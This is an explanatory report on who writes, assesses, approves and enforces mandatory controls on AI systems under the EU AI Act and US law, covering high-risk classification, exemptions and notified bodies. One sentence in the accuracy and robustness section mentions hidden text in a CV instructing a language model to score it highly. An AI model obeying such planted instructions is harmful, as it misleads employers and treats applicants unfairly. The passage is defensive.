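# Mandatory controls on deployed AI systems in the United States and the European Union: who approves them and who decides how strict they are

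## What a mandatory guardrail is and who is involved in checking it

A guardrail is a control that limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or how people use it. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon and a rule that a doctor must confirm any diagnosis that software proposes. Companies adopt many guardrails by choice. A guardrail is mandatory when the law requires a company to have it and sets a sanction for not having it. In the European Union (EU), most of these duties come from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The United States has no comparable general statute; Congress, federal agencies, the president and the states have each made some of the rules.

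Wherever the duty comes from, somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate control, check particular products, and act when one falls short. The body that writes a rule is often not the one that applies it, and in some cases the company selling a product is the only party that examines it before release. People often call all of this "approval", which obscures these differences.

### Kinds of control

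Technical controls work inside the system or at its edges. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans, among other things, AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator could produce either, so the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) list controls that its maker could use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting usage, and detecting abuse. The law doesn't require any specific control on this list, but the maker needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the recitals tie to the state of the art and to a demonstrable drop in the likelihood of such images. An official or a court will have to decide whether a given filter is good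 enough.

Human override is a technical control that depends on people. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which carry mandatory controls because of their use or the product they belong to. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or similar means. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

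Procedural controls govern the company's conduct, requiring it to assess risks, test the system and keep records. They make up most of the rules for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for such models. All nine call for the developer to write a safety framework, publish it, sometimes in redacted form, assess risks and take measures against them. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, S.B. 1047, would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. These states mostly require a frontier developer to have a process for choosing controls,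 but let it decide which ones to use.

Limits on use restrict what a system may be used for without changing its software. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must take measures to follow its instructions. The ban on sexual images restricts users in a similar way. A business breaks the law if it deliberately makes such images, even with a lawful generator, but not if it produces them by accident.

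### Mandatory or voluntary, before release or after

A control can be partly mandatory and partly voluntary. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which no statute enforces. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is also voluntary, but it sets out how signatories can meet legal duties that apply whether or not they sign. California's S.B. 53 requires developers to publish a framework but lets them set the risk thresholds in it. It therefore matters whether a law requires only that a control exist or also specifies how well it must work.

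Requirements also differ in when they apply. An ex ante requirement is a duty that a company must meet before it sells a system or puts it into use. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines these two moments. "Placing on the market" means first making a system available in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use, including the company's own use, so an employer that builds hiring software only for itself is still covered. An ongoing requirement continues while the system is in use, such as a duty to collect users' experience with it or to report serious incidents. Ex post enforcement is action after harm or a breach, such as a lawsuit, a fine or a recall.

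EU usage differs a little. Marcelin (2026) describes all checks on systems already on the market as ex post, including requests for documents, in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service. This groups routine inspection with punishment, although the two require different powers and staff.

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the EU procedure that establishes whether such a system meets the legal requirements. Changes to systems that keep learning after release are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment, so the provider partly determines when the next assessment is due.

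### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Recital 97 of the AI Act describes AI models as essential components that become AI systems only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they have some form of interface, according to the European Commission.

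The boundary between a model and a system is still unclear. Article 3 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as a kind of AI model but doesn't define "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 definitions of models, many of which defined a model only by its place in a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, refusal training changes the model, while an output filter is part of the system. A company that builds on somebody else's model may therefore get the refusal training with it but have to supply the output filter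 itself.

Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a control applies to an application or to its underlying model. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Those remedies applied only to the service, so the data may have remained embedded in the model.

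The AI Act assigns duties to companies by role. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. For example, a software firm that sells a diagnostic tool is a provider, and a hospital that uses the tool is a deployer.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. AI Act Register Pilot, a compliance product, gives the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose model to screen CVs and so takes on all the duties of a provider, perhaps without noticing. The original provider is then no longer considered the system's provider, but it must hand over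 documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the new provider has to rely on its contracts with suppliers for this help.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Digital Omnibus is a recent example. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it had confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead adopted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the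 product they belong to.

Member states do much of the enforcing. Each must name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The notifying authority designates notified bodies, the organisations that examine AI systems and must be independent of the companies they assess. The market surveillance authority inspects products already on sale. According to the European Commission, it can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Many governments have been slow to name these authorities. According to a tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 member states had designated both as of June 2026 and six had designated neither. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it began doing so on 2 August 2026.

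The US Congressional Research Service reported in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI. Congress could create such authority, but so far it has mostly relied on powers that agencies already have under statutes for their own sectors, such as medical devices. The president can direct those agencies by executive order, but an order binds private companies only where a statute authorizes it. States can pass their own laws unless federal law displaces them (preemption). CSIS notes that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

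### Four roles behind the word "approve"

The question of who approves an AI system covers four separate jobs: writing the requirement, assessing a particular system against it, permitting or stopping release, and punishing breaches. A favourable assessment is different from permission. For example, the CE marking on a European product is the provider's own statement that the product conforms, and no ministry issues it.

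Sometimes four parties do the four jobs. This happens when a company sells face recognition to private customers in the EU and has not followed the harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give those who apply them a presumption of compliance. Parliament and Council wrote the requirements, a notified body assesses the system, the company affixes the marking and releases it, and a national market surveillance authority can fine the company afterwards. If the buyer is a police or immigration authority, the market surveillance authority also acts as the notified body, so the office that passes the system could later punish a fault in it.

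The Digital Omnibus concentrates power further. With some exceptions, it gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same maker, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that too. The Commission can also impose fines, order a withdrawal or recall, and issue guidelines on what the rules mean, so the only part it does not control is the text of the law.

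Neither pattern is clearly better. A single body understands its own rules, but it has a reason to defend its earlier decisions. Separate bodies can correct one another, but the one that can stop a product may know little about it until something goes wrong. Letting a company assess itself raises a different concern. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the work on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice, says companies should not "grade their own homework".

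### Three examples

The four roles are divided very differently for software that ranks job applicants, an AI diagnostic device and a new frontier model. The EU entries describe duties that start in December 2027 for the hiring software and in August 2028 for the device.

| Example | Writes the requirement | Assesses the system | Permits or stops release | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
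| Hiring software, EU | Parliament and Council | The provider | No permission needed; national authority can order withdrawal | National authority |
| Hiring software, US | Congress, some states and cities | No federal assessor before use | No federal permission needed | Federal and state agencies, courts |
| Diagnostic device, EU | Parliament and Council | Notified body | Notified body must certify; national authority can order withdrawal | National authority |
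| Diagnostic device, US | Congress and the FDA | FDA | FDA | FDA and courts |
| Frontier model, EU | Parliament and Council; code of practice adds detail | The provider, often with outside evaluators | No permission needed; AI Office supervises | AI Office |
| Frontier model, US | State legislatures | The developer; outside auditors in Illinois | No general permission needed | State authorities |

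The hiring software has the lightest check before release. In the EU, the Act classes it as high-risk, but its provider follows a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body. In the US, federal anti-discrimination law applies to an employer's decisions whether or not the employer used software to help make them, and it mostly operates after a rejected applicant complains.

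For the diagnostic device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to holding every role. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It authorised most of them by finding them "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, so past authorisations help set the standard for new ones. The FDA is also working out what to require of devices that use generative AI, and has asked for public comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In the EU, the notified body that examines a device under medical device law also checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment.

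Frontier models are the least settled case. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but according to CSIS, they may do this internally. The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators but allows exceptions, such as when a provider cannot find suitable experts. In the United States, Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory, while legislators in California and New York removed the requirement before their bills became law.

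In 2026 the White House considered a compulsory review after Anthropic's Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Five developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, have agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluates models before release. Neither arrangement is a licensing system, in which release is unlawful until an authority permits it. However, on 12 June, before Congress had written any general requirement for frontier models, the government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos and a second model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

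## Which systems the EU counts as high-risk and what controls they must have

Before anyone in the EU assesses an AI system, its provider decides whether it is high-risk. An authority may or may not review that decision later. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out seven controls that apply only to high-risk systems.

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first category covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, with duties from 2 August 2028. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, with duties from 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment kept both categories but narrowed the first.

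### AI in regulated products

Annex I lists EU product laws that cover machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other products. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and the AI system is either that product or a safety component of it.

Software can be a safety component because its purpose is safety, such as stopping a machine that behaves abnormally, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with gas heating. Software that makes a household appliance burn gas more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating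 around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

The July amendment added a similar distinction to Article 6. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, quality control and the like no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a product needs an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference, that assessment no longer counts towards the second condition. A provider has more control over the purpose test than the failure test, because it writes the statement of purpose, while the effects of a failure don't depend on what it writes.

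For some products, including cars and aircraft, the Act's controls don't apply directly, even when the AI is high-risk. They apply only where that sector's own rules include them.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The second route, Article 6(2), depends on what a system is for. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by face or gait; recognising emotions |
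| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | Selecting applicants; monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring people's creditworthiness; deciding who gets public benefits |
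| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing the outcome of elections |

Only the listed uses count as high-risk, so a system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport chip isn't high-risk under the biometrics heading, according to the European Commission. It becomes high-risk if it also checks the face against a criminal database.

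Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Having a human take the final decision doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't remove a system from Annex III. If a provider markets a general-purpose system as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Read literally, this could make many general office assistants high-risk, even if their makers never thought they were selling recruitment software.

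### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. A program that books interview slots is part of recruitment, but it doesn't influence who gets the job. A provider can rely on the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions. It doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk under the product route.

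Condition (a) is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. For example, it may sort school applications by the grade each family applied for, or spot duplicate files. The European Commission no longer regards the task as narrow if the system labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores them.

Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing the language of a finished text or flagging contradictions in it. It does not cover a program that checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one.

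Condition (c) lets a system look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them. The standard example is software that flags grades inconsistent with a teacher's earlier marks. This is the most permissive of the four conditions, because the comparison may lead someone to change the original decision. However, a human must already have finished the assessment, and any change requires a proper human review. The system may report a discrepancy, but it may not work out its own criteria from old cases and propose a new result.

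Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks such as indexing, searching and linking files. It covers a tool that shows a benefits officer which legal provisions are relevant in general, but not one that recommends what to do with a particular claim, because that recommendation is part of the assessment.

The Commission's draft is not entirely consistent about how these conditions relate to the general test of harm. It says that a provider who meets a condition needs no separate risk assessment, even though some risk may remain. But it also says to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule against materially influencing decisions. An authority could therefore decide that a provider has not met a condition, even if the provider satisfies its wording.

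An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. As in EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. The rule also applies when a system profiles people other than those it was built to deal with. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool checks whether recruiters are departing from company policy and evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics in the process. It might otherwise have met condition (c), but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters.

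### What an exempt provider must document and register

A provider can use the exemption without any authority's approval. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it markets the system or puts it into service, and to register the system in an EU database. The July amendment left both duties in place. The provider must also give the assessment to a national authority on request.

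The draft guidelines list what the assessment should contain: the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition exempts it and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up the database entry before they buy. They have reason to, because the exemption also frees them from the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system, and they would acquire those duties if the provider were wrong about the exemption.

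Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

### The seven controls, applied to hiring software

For example, software that scores job applicants and ranks them for recruiters is high-risk, and its provider must build in or prepare the following controls.

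**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them, for as long as the system exists. For this software, an obvious risk is that it ranks women or people with disabilities too low. The provider must test it before release against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, which could include the largest gap it will accept between the shortlisting rates of men and women. The Act does not set a maximum gap. It requires only that the remaining risk be judged "acceptable", initially by the provider. If employers will use the software to recruit apprentices, the provider must also consider its effect on people under 18.

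**Data governance (Article 10).** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system. A record of one company's past hires could fail several of these requirements, because it reflects that company's old preferences and doesn't show how rejected applicants would have performed. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. To find them, it may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, and data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a allows the provider to use it where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

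**Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before release, the provider must write a file that shows how the software meets the requirements, and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies, and since July somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after release. For hiring software, an inspector would have to be able to follow from the file alone how the provider built and tested the scoring.

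**Logs (Article 12).** The software must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the search input that led to a match. For hiring software, it states only what the log is for, such as spotting risks and monitoring use, so the provider has some freedom to decide how much to record, including whether to log each applicant's score. The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so they may already be deleted if a complaint arrives a year later.

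**Information for deployers (Article 13).** The employer must receive instructions that state the software's purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. For instance, an employer could learn that the scores are less reliable for people with long career breaks. Article 13 does not require anyone to give this information directly to applicants.

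**Human oversight (Article 14).** For this software, the override duty means recruiters must be able to reject the ranking. How much this achieves depends on the design. If the screen shows only the five top-ranked candidates, a recruiter can overrule their order but has no reason to consider the sixth. The European Commission describes a similar problem at employment agencies, where caseworkers may rely heavily on rankings because they handle so many applications.

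**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The software must reach an "appropriate" level of all three, and the provider must declare the level of accuracy and how it measured it. Accuracy is hard to define because the employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. The provider might measure agreement with human recruiters instead, but software that copied their prejudices would then score well. If the software keeps learning after release, the provider must deal with feedback loops, such as training on shortlists the software produced. The provider must also protect the software against manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV that instructs a language model to give it a high score.

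Words such as "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave much room for interpretation. Technical standards should eventually narrow it, but most were still in development in October 2026, according to the updated version of *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

### Two versions of the same software

Suppose the company also sells a cheaper version that doesn't rank anyone. It extracts education and work history from CVs in different formats and puts them into a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example and treats the system as exempt. Its draft calls the task "narrow procedural", which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). Either condition would probably be enough to exempt the system. The provider would still have to document and register its assessment, but none of the seven controls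 would apply.

The draft classifies software that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. The software also evaluates personal aspects of the candidates, which is profiling, so it would not qualify for the exemption even if it met one of the four conditions.

Systems that fall between these two cases are harder to classify. Another of the Commission's high-risk examples is a tool that takes criteria from recruiters, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist of matching profiles. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for everyone with five years' experience gets something similar. The difference seems to be whether the software only retrieves records or judges who matches, and with modern search that can be a matter of degree. A provider that adds a "best match" button to its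 database has probably made it a high-risk system.

The provider also cannot split the ranking product into a harmless reading component and a separate scoring component, then claim the exemption for the reading component. The European Commission would assess the two as one system if together they influence a decision, and it says the same applies to linked AI agents.

Classification also depends on who uses the software. Under the draft, software that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves falls outside Annex III, but software that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to them is high-risk, because the agency's suggestions affect which jobs people hear about.

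Even the exempt version could harm applicants. If it misreads foreign degrees and leaves the education field blank, a recruiter's search will miss those applicants even though the tool ranked no one. The exemption is based on the assumption that such errors are rarely serious. That is plausible for most formatting tools, but a provider that uses the exemption doesn't have to run the Article 9 tests that might show its tool's errors are serious.

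### Who can move the boundary

Parliament and the Council wrote the two annexes and the exemption, but they gave the Commission power to change parts of them through delegated acts, which are binding rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It must consider, among other things, how many people the system affects, whether they can opt out, how much less power they have than the deployer, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. It can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided this doesn't reduce the overall protection under EU law. It cannot use this power to add a ninth area or alter Annex I, which changes only when lawmakers amend it or the product laws it lists.

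The Commission may add or loosen a condition for the exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that certain Annex III systems are harmless. But it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that the condition weakens protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

Under a further power added in July, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where AI in certain regulated products can skip some of the Act's requirements because the product's own safety law already protects people at least as well. A system could therefore still be classed as high-risk but have fewer than seven controls under the AI Act.

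The list in Annex III has not changed so far. The Commission must review it every year but missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It published the review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). Member states generally told the Commission that changes would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them.

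The guidelines may matter more in practice, because they explain how to read the Act's existing wording. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them and then postponed them again, citing the amount of feedback, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. It published a draft on 19 May, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it did not appear to have done so as of early December, so the examples above could still change.

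The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. But the compliance company Secure Privacy points out that market surveillance authorities will use them as a starting point, so a provider that departs from them will need well-argued documentation.

### Does self-classification invite evasion?

The objection to this arrangement is that the company choosing the classification has the most to gain from a low one. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note for employers, says that many organisations have looked to the exemption as a possible way to avoid the high-risk rules, which suggests some temptation to classify low. The note warns that the draft guidelines offer them only limited relief.

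Requiring a regulator to classify each system before release would arguably be unworkable. Annex III covers uses from credit scoring to border control, and an authority would have to rule on every interview scheduler and CV reader to find the few products that are wrongly described. Many countries would struggle to begin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several still lacked the necessary authorities after the July amendment.

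This is a good argument against classifying everything in advance, but it doesn't show that providers will classify honestly. The staff shortage that rules out advance decisions also makes later checks less likely. Nobody can yet measure how often providers misclassify their systems, because the duties for Annex III systems haven't started.

Registration gives authorities a list of exempt systems from which to pick the doubtful ones. However, this list covers only providers who accept that Annex III describes their system and then claim the exemption. A provider who decides that its product has no listed use doesn't have to register it or document that decision under Article 6(4). A company determined to avoid the rules would therefore do better to describe its ranking tool as general "talent analytics" than to claim that ranking is a narrow procedural task. The Commission's answer is to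 judge a product's purpose from all of the provider's materials, but an authority can do this only if it knows about the product.

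## Who approves a high-risk system in the EU

Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, the seven controls must be checked before release. For most systems in Annex III, the provider does this itself under Article 43 of the AI Act and needs no authority's approval. This applies to makers of hiring, credit-scoring and exam-marking software. Many people assume that a regulator or an independent body does the check. Even the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for telecoms and other networks, states on its website that notified bodies "must be involved" when an AI system is high-risk, which is wrong for most of Annex III.

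### The procedures in Article 43

Internal control, the procedure for software used in hiring, is the only procedure available in seven of the eight areas of Annex III (all except biometrics). The provider may still hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's report doesn't replace the provider's own assessment.

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prescribes little. The provider first verifies its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring after release match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the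 system. The maker of the hiring software, which set its own limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, therefore also decides whether that limit complies with the Act.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, point out that internal control examines the quality management system only once. A notified body would come back to audit it.

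**Biometrics.** Providers of remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems can choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. A provider must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied the standards only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part. Most of the standards are unfinished, so a notified body is compulsory for now. Once they are complete, a provider that follows them in full will be able to assess its own face recognition system, including one meant for the police.

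Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it has access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more tests or run its own. If all other checks fail to establish whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits.

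A provider can normally choose any notified body. For police, immigration and asylum systems, the market surveillance authority, usually a data protection authority, takes the notified body's place. For systems used by the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor does this. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Supervisor is also the notifying authority for those systems, so it would oversee assessors as well.

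**Regulated products.** Like the diagnostic device, AI in toys, lifts and similar products goes through the procedure in each product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The Digital Omnibus extends this rule to products that also appear in Annex III. A medical device that recognises emotions would therefore follow the medical device procedure instead of the biometrics procedure.

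The product laws differ widely, and some let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues give toys and certain watercraft as examples, and note that on a literal reading such products might not count as high-risk, because nothing strictly requires an outside assessment. The July amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. A high-risk toy could therefore be sold without any outside assessment once those standards exist.

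The same amendment closed a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had criticised. Under the original Article 43, some product procedures would have covered a device but not the organisation behind it. This matters for AI because a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or is hard to predict. The Commission's first draft added a check of the organisation but dropped the compulsory examination of the AI's documentation, which could have left some systems untested. The final text requires both, along with later audits.

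Another gap is that EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even those in its highest risk class. Because Article 6(1) depends on such an assessment, the seven controls do not apply to AI in these devices either. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software used to inform treatment decisions that could cause a patient's death.

**Systems under the AI Office.** Notified bodies, not the AI Office, will carry out the outside assessments for which the Office is responsible. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to entrust this work to them. They act on the Commission's behalf and lose the role if they do the work badly.

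| System | Who assesses it before release | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Provider | None at present |
| Biometrics for private buyers | Notified body | Provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | Market surveillance authority | Same as above |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | For some products, the manufacturer, if it applies standards covering both the product and its AI |

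### How a notified body gets its powers

A notified body is usually a private testing or certification company. To become one, a company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. According to DATUREX's *Art. 29 AI Act*, a reproduction of the legal text, the application must describe the procedures and types of AI system for which the company claims competence. It must also include an accreditation certificate if the company has one. The national accreditation body issues that certificate after checking the company against international standards for certifiers.

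The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that define the scope of each designation. Some codes refer to uses, such as emotion recognition, and others to technologies, such as generative AI or systems that process images. A company can therefore be designated for one kind of system but not another.

If the notifying authority is satisfied, it informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the assessment body is accredited and two months if it is not. The Commission then gives the body an identification number. It must also keep a public list of all such bodies and their permitted activities, as DATUREX's *Art. 35 AI Act* shows.

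The notifying authority continues to supervise the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If the Commission doubts a body's competence and the member state fails to act, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the designation.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part in developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The body must also carry liability insurance.

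The provider nevertheless pays the notified body directly, even when the Commission entrusts the assessment to that body. Independence here means that the body has no stake in the product, but it still has a reason to keep its customers. A provider could also look for a lenient body. The Act makes this harder by forbidding parallel applications to two bodies and by requiring each body to tell the others about approvals it has refused or withdrawn. Neither rule prevents a provider from applying first to a body with a reputation for leniency.

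### Certificates and the CE marking

A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for Annex III systems. The body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired.

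The CE marking is the provider's own statement and has no expiry date. It covers the AI Act and any other EU law that requires the marking. Software sold only in digital form can carry a digital version. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters "CE", so a buyer of face recognition software can see whether anyone outside the company examined it. But the marking on hiring software will look much the same however carefully the provider assessed it.

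Jacobs and colleagues warn that a provider can still be liable for a defect in a product that carries the marking, because a completed assessment often won't prove that the product meets every mandatory safety requirement.

### How many notified bodies exist

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that no notified body had been formally designated under the AI Act as of early 2026. Probably few, if any, have been designated since. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in its comments on the political deal behind the Digital Omnibus that designation could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027.

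In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation only confirms that a company is competent. DEKRA needs a designation before it can issue certificates under the Act, although a headline in BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026) called it the first to certify such technology. Many countries have, at least on paper, a notifying authority, which is the office that grants designations. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, an academic mapping of national regulators, records 28 of them.

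The shortage could keep new biometric systems off the market. A provider must use a notified body if the standards are incomplete, which is impossible until such bodies have been designated. If neither the standards nor the notified bodies are ready by 2 December 2027, a company could not lawfully launch a new emotion recognition system for private customers. Competitors with systems already on the market by then would have an advantage, because the high-risk rules apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly.

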